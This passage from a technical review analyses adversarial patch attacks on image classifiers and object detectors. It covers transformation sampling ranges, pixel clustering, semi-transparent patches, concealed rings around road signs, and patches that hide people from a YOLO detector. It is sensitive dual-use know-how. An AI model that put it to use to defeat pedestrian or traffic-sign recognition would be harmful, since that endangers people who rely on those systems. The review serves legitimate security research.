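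For size, Fendley and colleagues ran two sets of experiments with the patch upright. One sampled sizes from a chosen value up to the maximum, and the other from the minimum up to a chosen value. They tested both sets of patches over the whole range of sizes. Patches optimized at large sizes survived shrinking better than patches optimized at small sizes survived enlargement. They attribute this to resolution, arguing that with more pixels the optimization relies less on any one of them and finds patterns that remain when the image shrinks. They didn't test this explanation separately either.

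Patch size limited attack success whichever range of transformations the researchers sampled. Success dropped sharply once the patch's width fell below 30% of the image's edge, which is 9% of the area for a square patch in a square image. The researchers responded by making larger patches partly transparent.

They gave numbers only for position. They located the most and least salient places in each image (those with the most and least influence on the classifier's label) and optimized patches at one of these places or at random positions. The table gives the average success rate for 15 target labels of medium difficulty.

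| Position during optimization | Tested at most salient place | Tested at random places | Tested at least salient place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least salient | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Patches optimized for random positions did as well as specialized ones at the most salient places, but 12 percentage points worse at the least salient. Fendley and colleagues conclude that random positions are nearly as good as the best ones, but this holds only for the first two columns. The choice of target label mattered more than position. With random positions in both optimization and testing, success averaged 94.8% for the 15 easiest labels and 34.9% for the 15 hardest.

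A year later, three of the five researchers studied the same question with patches in simulated three-dimensional poses. In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) again attacked ResNet-50, but with 15 target labels in three groups of five. They varied the patch's rotation in its own plane, its turn away from the camera, and its distance, and averaged the success rate over the whole tested range, which was 360° for rotation, 180° for turn, and 10 metres for distance. Each cell below gives the averages in the same order as the ranges on its left.

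| Parameter and ranges sampled | Easy targets | Middle targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-plane rotation: 0°, ±45°, ±90°, ±180° | 8, 49, 65, 81% | 6, 35, 50, 49% | 1, 4, 2, 2% |
| Turn from camera: 0°, ±20°, ±40°, ±60° | 34, 43, 48, 52% | 26, 34, 45, 47% | 6, 9, 9, 7% |
| Distance: 7, 6–8, 5–9, 4–10 metres | 31, 53, 56, 67% | 22, 41, 52, 57% | 4, 13, 14, 20% |

Wider ranges raised average success in most cases, with smaller gains at the wide end. For the middle targets, extending the rotation range from ±90° to the full circle made no difference to the average. These results are compatible with the 2020 paper, although Lennon and colleagues present the benefit of wider ranges as a contrast with it. In both the 2020 and 2021 results, wider ranges generally raised average success and lowered the peak. For the middle targets, patches optimized without rotation came close to 100%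 success when upright and failed as soon as they were tilted, while those optimized over the full circle succeeded 40 to 80% of the time at every angle.

The average gives every tested angle the same weight, so it favors patches that work across a wide range of angles. If the camera always sees the patch upright, the patch with the worst average in the rotation row would be the best choice.

The first entry in each row shows how far a patch works beyond the single condition it was optimized for. For easy targets, 34% success over 180° of turn is equivalent to complete success over about 61°, while 8% success over 360° of rotation is equivalent to complete success over about 29°. This suggests that views differing in turn have more similar gradients than views differing in rotation, although Lennon and colleagues didn't compare gradients. Such similarity would also explain why widening the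 range of turns reduced success so little. The span of angles with at least 90% success grew as the range widened.

Geometry limits that growth. Success fell steeply when patches were turned about 60°, and by 70° almost all of them had failed, including those optimized for angles up to ±60°. A flat patch turned by 70° appears only a third as wide as it does head-on, so little of the pattern reaches the model, and sampling those angles more often can't restore the missing detail.

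In the 2021 experiment, every patch received 200 batches of 32 images, so the differences between ranges don't come from some patches getting more optimization steps or more draws per step. Wider ranges got fewer draws per degree, though, so they may look slightly worse than they would with longer optimization.

Lennon and colleagues also sampled rotation and turn together and tested the patches on a grid of both. Success along each axis closely matched the results for that parameter alone, and they found few if any interactions. They simulated all these views by pasting patches into photographs and did not vary the lighting.

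*AngleRoCL* (2025) also finds that directly optimized patches do well at the angles used in training and poorly at others. It trains a text-to-image generator to produce patches that work at many angles. The method uses nine angles, all in the horizontal plane, and the paper does not establish how densely to sample angles or how to weight them.

### Wider ranges in reconstructed scenes

*AdvScene* tests ranges on patches placed in reconstructions of real scenes. The reconstructions use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs. An algorithm adjusts the blobs until they reproduce a set of photographs, and a renderer can then show the scene from new camera positions.

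The attacker starts from one view of the scene, called the anchor view, and optimizes a flat patch covering 20% of the target object. AdvScene then attaches this patch to the object's surface in the reconstruction and leaves it unchanged. The renderer varies nine properties of the camera and its position, including distance, horizontal and vertical viewing angle, and zoom. It produces three noisy variants for each of 91 values per property, or 2,457 images per scene. In a separate check, attacks succeeded about as often overall in these renderings as in photographs of printed patches.

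The test of range runs targeted attacks on image classifiers using scenes from CO3D, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken from many angles. It compares four levels of EOT. The first uses only the anchor view, and the other three use the following settings.

| Setting | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-plane rotation | ±5° | ±20° | ±30° |
| Scale | 0.95–1.05 | 0.7–1.25 | 0.6–1.4 |
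| Shift | 3 pixels | 12 pixels | 18 pixels |
| Colour, brightness and contrast factors | 0.95–1.05 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.65–1.35 |
| Size of perspective distortion | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Lowest camera resolution, as a share of full | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Views per optimization step | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Without EOT, the patch almost never worked away from the anchor view. Weak EOT helped slightly. Strong EOT gave much higher success around the favourable distances and over a wider span of viewing angles. Very strong EOT did about as well as strong EOT or slightly better near the anchor view, but its advantage was inconsistent. The paper interprets this as a threshold effect, in which the ranges must be large enough to match the changes in the scene and extending them further adds little.

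The number of views per step doubles with each increase in range, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Part of the improvement from weak to strong EOT may come from averaging eight gradients per step instead of four. The result may be flat from strong to very strong because wider ranges stopped helping, or because they began to hurt and the extra views made up for the loss. Running the weak ranges with 16 views and the very strong ranges with four would separate these possibilities. Wang and colleagues used this kind of crossed design to separate the effects of range and weights in their tests on stop signs.

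The ranges for rotation, scale, shift and colour all grow together across the levels, and the weak level also omits rounding colours to 8 bits. However, AdvScene attributes most of the benefit to geometry, based on a separate test of components. The evidence for a threshold comes from four levels, with none between ±5° and ±20°, so a smooth rise over that interval would produce the same results.

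AdvScene also compared patches of different sizes. Larger patches generally succeeded more often, but all sizes lost effectiveness at unfavourable distances and steep angles. In the linear model, a bigger budget, such as a larger patch, can always restore the gain, but the AdvScene and Lennon results both indicate that some views show too little of the patch for that to work.

AdvScene's patches also specialize to the scene they were optimized in. Each comes from one view of one scene, whereas Fendley and colleagues optimized theirs over many background images. When AdvScene took a patch optimized for an object in one scene and placed it on the same kind of object in another, targeted success fell nearly to the rate without any patch. The four EOT levels don't address this because their sampled ranges change the picture of the patch and its surroundings, but never the scene.

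### Restricting the pattern to coarse clusters

An attacker can also keep the same ranges and exclude patterns that are lost when the image changes size. When a camera moves away, or software shrinks an image, neighbouring colours blend. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels becomes uniform grey when shrunk to half its width and height, while a checkerboard of 8-by-8-pixel blocks keeps its pattern.

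Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, built this restriction into a patch that hides people from a detector. At each optimization step, the attack uses the SLIC algorithm to group nearby pixels of similar colour and paints each group in its average colour. It then applies the usual random rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and noise.

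Earlier attacks chose the groups once, before optimizing. Bagley and colleagues form them again as the patch changes and send gradients back through the grouping. If $C$ holds the colours of the original pixels and $\hat C$ the colours after grouping, then

$$\frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial C} = A \Gamma A^\top$$

where $A$ records which group each pixel belongs to and $\Gamma$ divides by the number of pixels in each group. Multiplying the detector's gradient by this matrix gives every pixel the average gradient of its group. Differences within a group cancel, so the optimization can't build up detail finer than the groups. The formula treats the groups as fixed during each step, on the assumption that a small change in colour won't move a pixel to another group.

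In the linear model, this constraint gives the pattern less freedom, which limits how much it can gain in any one view. But the remaining coarse structure should have a similar effect at different sizes, which would raise $\rho$ between near and distant views. The lost freedom did matter, because the attack was ineffective with fewer than 1,000 groups. Success rose steeply at about 1,000 groups and didn't improve further up to 4,000.

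Bagley and colleagues optimized the patches against the YOLOv2 detector and tested them by pasting them into photographs of people. They report average precision, a measure of detection quality. It is 100% here on the unaltered images, and a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random pixels | 92.23% |
| Thys and colleagues' 2019 patch | 24.97% |
| The same method without the penalty on unprintable colours | 44.60% |
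| Grouping applied after optimization | 30.64% |
| Grouping during optimization, 4,000 groups | 22.23% |
| Grouping during optimization, 3,600 groups | 16.28% |

Like the 44.60% patch, the clustered patches were made without the penalty on unprintable colours, so that patch is the closest control. The clustered patches improve on it by 22 to 28 percentage points, and on the published 2019 patch by 3 to 9 points. The two clustered patches differ only in their number of groups, yet their scores are 6 points apart, which is more than the gap between the weaker one and the 2019 patch. A single run of each therefore gives only a rough idea of the benefit. Bagley and colleagues also chose these two settings after trying cluster counts from 500 to 4,000, which may slightly favour the clustered patches in this comparison.

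The physical tests give more direct evidence about size. Bagley and colleagues displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, from 2 to 9 metres away and at horizontal angles up to 45° to either side. The screen kept each patch in the same place, but it meant the tests did not cover printing. The clustered patches beat the 2019 patch at most distances and angles. But all the optimized patches tended to weaken with distance, and their effect sometimes changed sharply between neighbouring distances. In trials with real people moving and turning, both kinds of patch hid the wearer only some of the time.

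No experiment in the paper compares coarse clusters with a wider range of sampled sizes, so it doesn't show which works better for the same optimization effort. Like clustering, the total variation penalty used in many attacks suppresses fine detail, by discouraging differences between neighbouring pixels. In AdvScene, a stronger penalty gave modest gains near the anchor view but left the range of workable distances and angles much the same. Bagley and colleagues found almost no difference in digital tests between clustered patches made with and without the penalty.

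### Penalizing uneven success

An attack can minimize both the average and the spread of its results across views. Suppose one pattern reduces the correct label's probability to 0.05 in three views but leaves it at 0.9 in a fourth, while another reduces it to 0.3 in all four. The first has the lower average, 0.26 against 0.30, but the classifier still recognizes the object in the fourth view. The standard deviations are 0.37 and 0, so an attack that also minimizes the spread can favour the second pattern.

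Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, minimize three quantities: the average probability of the correct label over random rotations, its standard deviation, and the size of the perturbation. The average is needed because a pattern that fails equally in every view also has a low standard deviation. An evolutionary algorithm recombines and mutates a population of 500 candidate perturbations over 2,000 generations. It produces a set of compromises among the three quantities from which a person chooses, so they don't have to be combined into one score with preset weights. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works when the attacker can't compute gradients.

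They tested the idea on one 32-by-32-pixel picture of a frog and a small classifier, sampling rotations up to ±60°. For the compromise they selected, the probability of "frog" stayed between 0.9% and 5.9% at nine angles from −60° to 60°. Without the attack, the classifier already mistook the picture for a cat at −60° and −45°, so the attack changed the outcome at only seven of the nine angles. The wrong label also varied with the angle among cat, truck, bird and deer, so the attack would not suit someone who wanted one particular label.

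Suzuki and colleagues didn't run the same search on the average alone, so the even result can't be credited to the standard deviation term. In the linear model, if all gradients have the same length and the same cosine with one another, the best average perturbation already gives every view an equal gain, so penalizing the spread changes nothing. The penalty can help when some views, such as steep angles and long distances, are harder than others. It then shifts part of the budget from the easy views to the hard ones, but that part is wasted on any view that shows too little of the pattern for the attack to succeed.

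## How wider ranges change the visibility of the perturbation

In the linear model, an attacker who samples twenty moderately dissimilar views needs about twice the budget of an attacker who samples one view to get the same gain in each view. The budget limits how far the object may differ from the original, so an attacker who raises it to cover a wider range may succeed but make the change easier to see. Athalye and colleagues write in their 2018 paper, "Generally, the larger the distribution, the larger the perturbation required." For example, they say an image needs less change to stay adversarial under rotations of up to 30° than under rotation, shifting and rescaling together. They also say textures on solid objects generally need more change than flat images.

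### How well the measurements support the rule

Athalye and colleagues make these comparisons only in words. In their tables, the average perturbation size, measured as distance per pixel in LAB colour space, is $5.6\times10^{-5}$ for the 1,000 flat images and $5.9\times10^{-3}$ for the 200 rendered objects, about 105 times larger. The rendered objects were still classified as the target label less often (83.4% of views against 96.4%). This fits the rule, but the two experiments differ in much more than the range of transformations.

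Neither distribution contains the other, so it isn't clear which is larger. The flat images had to work despite noise, brightness changes and a wider range of sizes, while the rendered objects had to work from every side.

The two experiments also set the visibility penalty $\lambda$ differently. All the flat images shared one fixed value, while for the rendered objects, Athalye and colleagues kept the texture with the smallest $\lambda$ that still succeeded in 90% of 100 held-out views. A smaller $\lambda$ penalizes visible change less, so taken literally, this rule picks the most visible texture that passed. They may have meant the largest $\lambda$, which would suit an attacker who wants concealment. Average success was 83.4%, so some objects must have missed the 90% mark, and the paper doesn't state which textures the researchers kept for those objects.

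Even the factor of 105 is uncertain, because "$\ell_2$ distance per pixel" is ambiguous. The colours of the rendered objects changed about 105 times as much if the figure is an average of distances, or about 10 times as much if it is an average of squared distances.

If the attacker requires success in every view, widening the range can't shrink the smallest sufficient perturbation, because any pattern that works over the wider range also works over the narrower range inside it. But an EOT attack optimizes an average, so adding easy views can reduce the perturbation needed. Suppose a pattern succeeds in 80% of distant views and in every close-up. If the attacker extends the range from distant views alone so that half the draws are close-ups, the pattern's average success rate rises to 90%. An attacker who needs 90% could then use a smaller perturbation over the wider range than over the distant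 views alone.

A direct test would keep the picture, target label and required success rate fixed, widen one range in steps, and record the smallest perturbation that works at each step. Athalye and colleagues did not publish such a test. However, the sampling distribution for their 3D-printed objects had to allow for printing errors, and they expect that a smaller perturbation would have been enough with a better printer or a finer model of the colours it can produce. Ji and colleagues write that physical attacks typically need much larger perturbations than digital ones, but they don't measure the difference.

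### When no perturbation is large enough

Athalye and colleagues also describe a distribution that defeats the attack however large the perturbation is allowed to be. If the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value between 0 and 1, the model receives pure noise regardless of the attacker's pattern. It returns the target label as often as it would for any such noise, and the gradient with respect to the pattern is zero.

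A transformation that replaces more pixels with noise requires a larger perturbation. Suppose it replaces each pixel with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Changing a pixel in the pattern by $\delta$ then changes its average value at the model's input by $(1-p)\delta$. If the model responds linearly, the attacker needs a change of $\delta/(1-p)$ to keep the same average gain, which is twice as much at $p = 0.5$ and ten times as much at $p = 0.9$. Since a pixel can change by at most 1, an attack that needs a change of 0.05 without the noise reaches that limit at $p = 0.95$.

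Rotation and rescaling are less destructive because they leave most of the pattern in the picture. In the linear model, the required perturbation budget levels off as the attacker adds views, as long as the views have something in common.

### Visibility as an average over sampled views

In an EOT attack, the size of a perturbation depends on the sampling distribution as well as the finished object, because the penalty applies to the expected distance, which is an average over the simulated views. The rule instead treats size as something anyone could measure on the finished object.

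Some changes add less to this average than others. If the underside of an object appears in only a tenth of the draws, altering it adds about a tenth as much to the average as altering an equally large area that is always in view. Fine detail adds almost nothing in distant views, where the object is small in the picture and neighbouring pixels that the attack has made alternately lighter and darker blend back to the original colour. A person standing next to the object would still see the speckle.

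If the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, the distance between the altered picture and the original no longer measures how visible the perturbation is. The same random values overwrite both, so the distance is zero and even the most garish pattern would satisfy any limit.

### A worked example with dim light

Lighting gives a simple case in which the range changes what the budget permits. Suppose each draw multiplies the pixel values by a light factor $c$. A texture change of size $\lvert\delta\rvert$ then appears in the picture as a change of size $c\lvert\delta\rvert$. If $\bar c$ is the mean light factor and the limit on the expected distance is $D$, then

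$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\lvert\delta\rvert\big] = \bar c\,\lvert\delta\rvert \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lvert\delta\rvert \le \frac{D}{\bar c}$$

Athalye and colleagues drew the light factors for their printed objects uniformly from 0.5 to 2.0, with a mean of 1.25. If an attacker samples only dim light, from 0.5 to 1.0, the mean is 0.75. Under the same limit $D$, the texture may change by $0.80D$ with the wide range and by $1.33D$ with the dim one, which is 1.67 times as much.

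Here the wider range permits the smaller change to the texture, even though it contains the whole dim range. The pattern reaches the model scaled by the same light factors, so if the model responds linearly, the average gain is the same in both cases and the larger change only makes up for the dimness. But people who look at the object in normal light, where $c = 1$, see a change one-third above the nominal limit if the attacker sampled dim light, and one-fifth below it if the attacker sampled the wide range.

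One of the example's two simplifications is that the distance $d$ grows in proportion to the pixel difference, which isn't true in LAB. LAB coordinates follow roughly the cube root of light intensity, and intensity rises roughly as the 2.2nd power of the stored pixel value. Multiplying the pixel values by $c$ therefore multiplies a small LAB difference by about $c^{0.73}$. This factor averages 0.81 for the dim range and 1.16 for the wide one, which reduces the ratio from 1.67 to about 1.44.

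The example also assumes that no pixel value goes above 1 and gets clipped. This holds for dark and medium pixels, with values up to 0.5. A light pixel with value 0.8 reaches the maximum whenever $c$ is above 1.25, which is half the draws from the wide range. In those draws, the original and a slightly altered pixel both become 1, so the difference between them disappears. The mean factor for that pixel falls from 1.25 to about 0.44, below the dim range's 0.75, so the wide range permits the larger change for light colours. The two ranges have the same mean factor at a pixel value of about 0.63.

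Athalye and colleagues penalize the distance instead of capping it, so these ratios wouldn't apply exactly to their attack. Still, two attacks with the same numerical budget but different lighting ranges can produce objects that look quite different to a bystander.

### Size and opacity of a patch

Adversarial patches can usually contain any colour, so a limit on colour change doesn't measure how visible they are. People notice a patch because it is large, because it hides what lies behind it, or because it looks out of place. To make a patch more robust, the attacker mainly has to make it larger.

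Fendley and colleagues found that success drops sharply when the patch spans less than 30% of the image's edge, so a patch meant to work at longer distances must be larger. If a classifier receives the whole frame of a camera with a 60° field of view, the frame spans about $1.15d$ at distance $d$, and a patch that fills 30% of its width must be about $0.35d$ wide. This is 35 centimetres at 1 metre and 1.7 metres at 5 metres. Doubling the longest distance doubles the required width and quadruples the area. The patch can be smaller if the system first crops the picture around the object. The 30% figure comes from one classifier, ResNet-50, and may differ for others.

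To get a larger patch without hiding more of the scene, Fendley and colleagues made it partly transparent. They gave each patch pixel an opacity $M_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 and blended the patch $p$ with the image $x$:

$$x'_{ij} = M_{ij}\,p_{ij} + (1 - M_{ij})\,x_{ij}$$

The attack optimizes the patch's opacities and colours together, and each sampled transformation moves both in the same way. Fendley and colleagues call the mean opacity the patch's obtrusiveness, and they add its square to the loss with a weight $\gamma$. They start with a large $\gamma$, so that the optimization first finds a faint patch, and lower $\gamma$ each time the loss settles. The loss tends to jump after each change, and they found that waiting for it to settle again was critical to getting working patches.

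They optimized semi-transparent patches measuring 40% to 50% of the image's edge length, placed upright at random positions. For each one, they made a smaller opaque control patch with the same target label and the same obtrusiveness score. On 512 held-out images, the semi-transparent patches generally succeeded more often than their controls, whether the target label was easy, moderately hard or hard to produce. The paper reports these results only as plots.

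Comparing a large faint patch with a small opaque one requires a slightly different measure from the one in the paper. The printed formula divides a patch's total opacity by the patch's own area, so every opaque patch scores 1 whatever its size. The two totals are comparable only if both are divided by the same area, such as that of the whole image. A patch that spans 45% of the image's edge and has a mean opacity of 0.4 then corresponds to an opaque patch spanning about 28%. That control is just under the size at which opaque patches lose much of their success, so part of the advantage may come from how small the controls were.

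Mean opacity also leaves out colour. A half-transparent patch that differs from its background by 0.1 changes each pixel by 0.05, while one that differs by 0.8 changes each pixel by 0.4, yet both have the same score. Fendley and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tied the score to human perception and describe it as roughly a measure of how much of the scene the patch hides. They also kept the patch upright, which they call a best case. The experiment therefore shows that greater transparency can offset a larger size within one narrow set of ranges, but not how much more size or opacity a wider set would require.

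*GRAPHITE* (2020) presents an attack framework that automatically chooses which region to alter and can work from the model's output label alone, without gradients. The attacker balances the size of this region (the mask) against robustness to transformations and the number of queries to the model. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, the attacks achieved "non-negligible" robustness for 92.2% of pairs of original sign and target label, with an average mask size of 10.5% and 566 queries. Because "non-negligible" is a weak standard, this result shows that small masks often give some robustness, but not how much larger a mask has to be to give a lot.

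### Larger patches and weaker colours in AdvScene

In *AdvScene*, larger patches were stronger but still failed at unfavourable distances and steep angles. Changing the shape from square to round made little difference.

To restore the apparent width of a flat patch turned by an angle $\theta$, the attacker must widen it by a factor of $1/\cos\theta$, which is 2 at 60°, 2.9 at 70° and 5.8 at 80°. Extending the range from 60° to 80° would therefore require a patch nearly three times as wide. A patch that already covers a fifth of the object's face could not be widened enough for 80°, because it can grow at most fivefold before it covers the whole face. Widening the patch also changes the pattern's proportions, which this calculation ignores but the optimization would have to take into account.

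Another *AdvScene* experiment seems to conflict with the rule that more robust perturbations are more visible. It adds an $\ell_2$ penalty, which discourages large pixel values or changes across the whole patch and can make the pattern look less aggressive. Patches made with no, low, medium and high penalties had largely overlapping success rates across distances and viewing angles. *AdvScene* concludes that an attacker can limit a patch's magnitude without greatly narrowing the set of views in which it works, and that visual magnitude and robustness are "not always in direct conflict".

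The linear model shows why this result is compatible with the rule. A limit on the perturbation reduces success only in views where the attack barely succeeds. If a patch has four times the effect it needs in a favourable view, it still succeeds there at half strength. At a steep angle, where few of its pixels reach the camera, it may fail at any strength. Success rates would then stay flat as the penalty grows, until the penalty is large enough to affect the favourable views.

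The experiment also varied the penalty at fixed transformation ranges, whereas the rule describes how the required perturbation changes with the ranges. Testing the rule would require repeating the four penalties at several of the EOT levels that *AdvScene* already uses. If the rule holds for patches, a strong penalty should reduce success more under wide ranges than under narrow ones. It would also help to measure how conspicuous the finished patches are. The paper plots only success for each penalty, so the curves might overlap because even the high penalty changed the patches only a little.

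The most likely reading of these results, together with those on size, is that the trade-off exists for patches but involves area more than colour. An attack that adjusts every pixel slightly can already use the whole surface, so it needs stronger colour changes to work across more views. A patch starts with strong colours in a small region, so weakening them somewhat makes the attack only slightly less effective, but the patch needs more area to work from distant and angled views. None of these experiments measures how much more area a patch needs when the range widens by a given amount.

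### A narrow patch around the edge of a sign

Ji and colleagues prioritize concealment because a patch on a road sign must go unnoticed for a long time. They reason that drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle of a sign and would easily notice a patch there, so the attack places it in a thin ring along the sign's outline, which a segmentation model finds automatically. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, or about 5 pixels in their classifiers' 128-pixel images, and it covers under 10% of the image's pixels on average. As described earlier, the attack samples narrow transformation ranges.

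Its loss function includes terms that help the ring blend in by penalizing extreme and highly saturated colours and by matching the ring's texture to that of the sign around it. The main colour term penalizes a LAB distance above 12 between the ring and its surroundings. On the scale that Ji and colleagues cite, differences below 1 are imperceptible, those from 2 to 10 are slight, and those from 10 to 49 are "clearly noticeable". Their threshold is therefore in the noticeable range, which they describe as a compromise with attack success. The distance also compares average colours, so a ring of strongly contrasting light and dark spots could score close to zero. The texture terms are meant to discourage such patterns, but their weight also depends on the average colour difference, and they take full effect only when it is below the threshold.

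The table shows how often the attack changed the classifier's answer to any wrong label. The digital figures are the best each attack reached during 100 rounds of training, on 265 images. For the printed tests, Ji and colleagues took patterns optimized against one classifier, GTSRB-CNN, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight.

| Classifier | Digital, optimized for this classifier | Printed, optimized for GTSRB-CNN |
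|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet18 | 89.2% | 46.7% |
| ResNet50 | 80.1% | 51.7% |

The two figures for GTSRB-CNN suggest that printing lowered the attack's success rate by about 6 percentage points, but the real loss was probably larger. Ji and colleagues started with patterns that had already succeeded digitally and printed the ones that had transferred best to other classifiers. In digital retests, such patterns fooled the classifier they came from almost every time, so the relevant drop is from nearly 100% to 78.3%. Choosing patterns that transferred well probably also raised the printed results for the other three classifiers.

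The photographs covered distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres and angles of 0° and 15° to either side. Success was similar at all three angles and fell with distance. A sign turned by 15° still appears 97% as wide as it does head-on, so the similar results across angles are only weak evidence of how the attack would work on a car passing a sign at the roadside.

Ji and colleagues measured concealment with scores that compare the altered image with the original. On the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, the ring scored 0.929, an attack that changes pixels all over the image scored 0.783, and one that imitates shadows scored 0.818. The ring also had the lowest average pixel change of the three, at 6.3 against 10.4 and 19.1. The "Google patch", a conspicuous square of the kind that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017, had the highest similarity, at 0.959. It measured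 24 by 24 pixels and covered only 3.5% of the image, so it had little effect on the index, which averages over the whole picture. Such scores favor small patterns even when they are glaring, and the mean-opacity score has the same weakness.

Ji and colleagues weighed attack success against visibility for only one setting, the width of the ring. They compared widths of 2%, 4% and 6% on ResNet18 and found that attacks with wider rings succeeded more often, but the widest ring covered important parts of the sign. They chose 4% after looking at sample images.

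A thin ring would be hard to make effective over a wide range of distances. If a sign spans 40 pixels in a car's camera, a 4% ring is less than 2 pixels wide, and the classifier receives hardly any of its texture. Widening the ring to compensate would bring it closer to the symbol in the middle, where drivers look. Ji and colleagues leave tests with human viewers to future work, so it is unknown whether drivers would notice even the 4% ring.

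## Which transformations contribute to success

Each transformation an attacker samples adds views on which the pattern must work, which can lower its peak success or force the attacker to make it larger. The attacker therefore has a reason to leave out transformations that don't help. Researchers look for these with a component test, in which they optimize one pattern with each group of transformations and compare the patterns' success rates on the same views. If the views differed, one pattern could score higher because its views were easier.

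### Why the effects need not add up

Suppose a quarter of the test views show the pattern rotated, a quarter show it in dim light, a quarter show it both rotated and in dim light, and a quarter show it with neither change. Suppose also that a pattern survives rotation only if the attack sampled rotations, and survives dim light only if the attack sampled dim light.

| Sampled during optimization | Success when angle and light vary | Success when only the angle varies |
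|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 50% |
| Rotation | 50% | 100% |
| Dim light | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

In the middle column, rotation and dim light each add 25 points alone, but together they add 75. The extra 25 points come from the quarter of the views that are both rotated and dim, where only the last pattern works. In the right-hand column, sampling dim light adds nothing because the test has no dim views. The ranking of the transformations therefore depends on which views the experimenter chose for scoring.

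Two groups can also have overlapping effects. Blur and reduced resolution both remove fine detail, so sampling either one discourages the attack from relying on it. Suppose each alone raises success from 40% to 70%, and the two together raise it to 72%. Adding either group by itself improves success by 30 points, but removing either one from the full set lowers it by only 2 points. A reader who saw only the removal results could wrongly conclude that neither group matters. Testing every combination avoids this problem but requires $2^k$ tests for $k$ groups.

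This is compatible with the earlier result of Lennon and colleagues, who found few if any interactions between in-plane rotation and turn. Two transformations can show no interaction when their effects on the success rate multiply rather than add, as in the middle column, where sampling rotation doubles the rate with or without dim light. Lennon and colleagues also judged the interactions from heat maps, and they tested only two geometric transformations, so their result doesn't extend to pairs such as rotation and lighting.

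### Geometry, blur and camera effects in AdvScene

The component test in *AdvScene* uses the reconstructed scenes and targeted attacks from its test of range sizes. It optimizes patches with three groups of transformations and compares them with patches from the full set:

- geometry: cropping, perspective, rotation, shift and scale
- blur: blurring, noise and JPEG compression
- camera: downscaling the picture and rounding its colours to 8 bits

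In *AdvScene*, patches made with only geometric transformations succeeded almost as often as those made with the full set across viewing angles, but they worked over a narrower range of distances. Patches made with only the blur group or only the camera group had near-zero success at most angles and distances, about the same as patches made without EOT. The paper presents these results as curves, without figures for the gaps.

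The blur and camera groups probably failed on their own because neither moves the patch. The patch has the same position, size and angle in every draw, so the attack can rely on its exact alignment with the object. In the linear model, the draws are near-copies of the anchor view, and averaging over them does little to make the attack work from other viewpoints.

These groups may still help once the attack also samples geometry. Blurring or shrinking a picture removes fine detail, as moving the camera away does, which could explain the full set's advantage over distance. But the full set also changes colour, brightness, contrast and gamma (a curve that lightens or darkens the mid-tones most), and *AdvScene* did not test these changes separately. The advantage could come from any of the groups added to geometry or from a combination. Removing one group at a time from the full set would narrow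 this down.

The distance result also needs some caution because renderings are least reliable at long range. *AdvScene* checked its renderings against photographs of printed patches in seven scenes. Beyond 3 metres, the patches succeeded in 42% of renderings but 25% of photographs at angles under 15°, and in 35% of renderings but 20% of photographs at angles from 15° to 45°. The component test measures distance as a multiple of the anchor distance, so the share of its views beyond 3 metres varies by scene.

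*AdvScene* tested the geometry group only as a whole. When it varied one camera property at a time, tilting the camera, which rotates the picture in its own plane, reduced success less than most other changes. *AdvScene* attributes this to the patch keeping its size and shape in the picture. The patches were optimized with the default setting, which samples rotations of up to 20°, so sampling may also have made them tolerant of tilt. Lennon and colleagues found that patches optimized without rotation failed as soon as they were tilted, although their size and shape hardly changed. Sampling rotations therefore probably accounts for at least part of the tolerance.

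### Transformations that help everywhere and those that depend on distance

In *Assessing the Impact of Transformations on Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Sava, Schulze and colleagues (2022) compared attacks made with different transformations at several distances and angles. They concluded that some transformations are essential whatever the target class. These transformations also appear to give the pattern shapes that resemble the target, which is plausible because a rough outline is still recognizable after a change of view that destroys fine texture.

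The essential transformations alone did not make an attack physically robust. Which others to add seemed to depend on the situation, and some that helped at long range did not help at close range. An earlier bachelor's thesis on attacking an object detector, Sava's *Robust Physical Attacks on Neural Networks* (2021), similarly concludes that some transformations are essential for a robust attack and that others control the position in which the attack works best.

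Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023), who include three of the four researchers on the 2022 paper, report in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* that the earlier work found no clear correlation between particular combinations of transformations and robustness, and that no algorithm exists for finding the best combination for a given situation. They therefore optimized a patch for every combination they considered.

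The baseline was ShapeShifter, an EOT attack on object detectors that transforms the patch as a flat image. Resizing and shifting were always on. Brightness, contrast, motion blur, noise, hue, rotation and shear were each optional, which gives $2^7 = 128$ patches per target class. A second method, Transcender, instead uses a rendered scene in which a virtual camera moves around a barrel, a sign or a billboard carrying the patch. With five optional image changes and seven possible sets of objects, it produced $2^5 \times 7 = 224$ patches per class.

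Răduţoiu and colleagues showed each patch on a screen to three webcams placed 70 centimetres apart, at three distances. These were 1 to 2 metres according to the text, but 0.5 to 1.5 metres according to a caption. The YOLOv3 detector processed each camera's image separately. A patch's score is the number of cameras that detected the target class, multiplied by the sum of the three detection scores, so the maximum is 9. The table shows the average score for the best fifth of the patches.

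| Target class | Flat transformations (ShapeShifter) | Rendered objects (Transcender) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 0.33 | 2.46 |
| Stop sign | 1.91 | 5.42 |
| Car | 7.34 | 5.46 |
| Person | 6.69 | 7.13 |

For traffic lights, even the best fifth of the 128 flat combinations scored close to zero, so no choice of image changes made flat geometry work well on this target. Rendering, which gives more realistic geometry, raised the score greatly for traffic lights and stop signs, barely raised it for people, and lowered it for cars. The two methods also ran for different numbers of passes through the training data (15 and 20), so geometry may not explain the whole difference.

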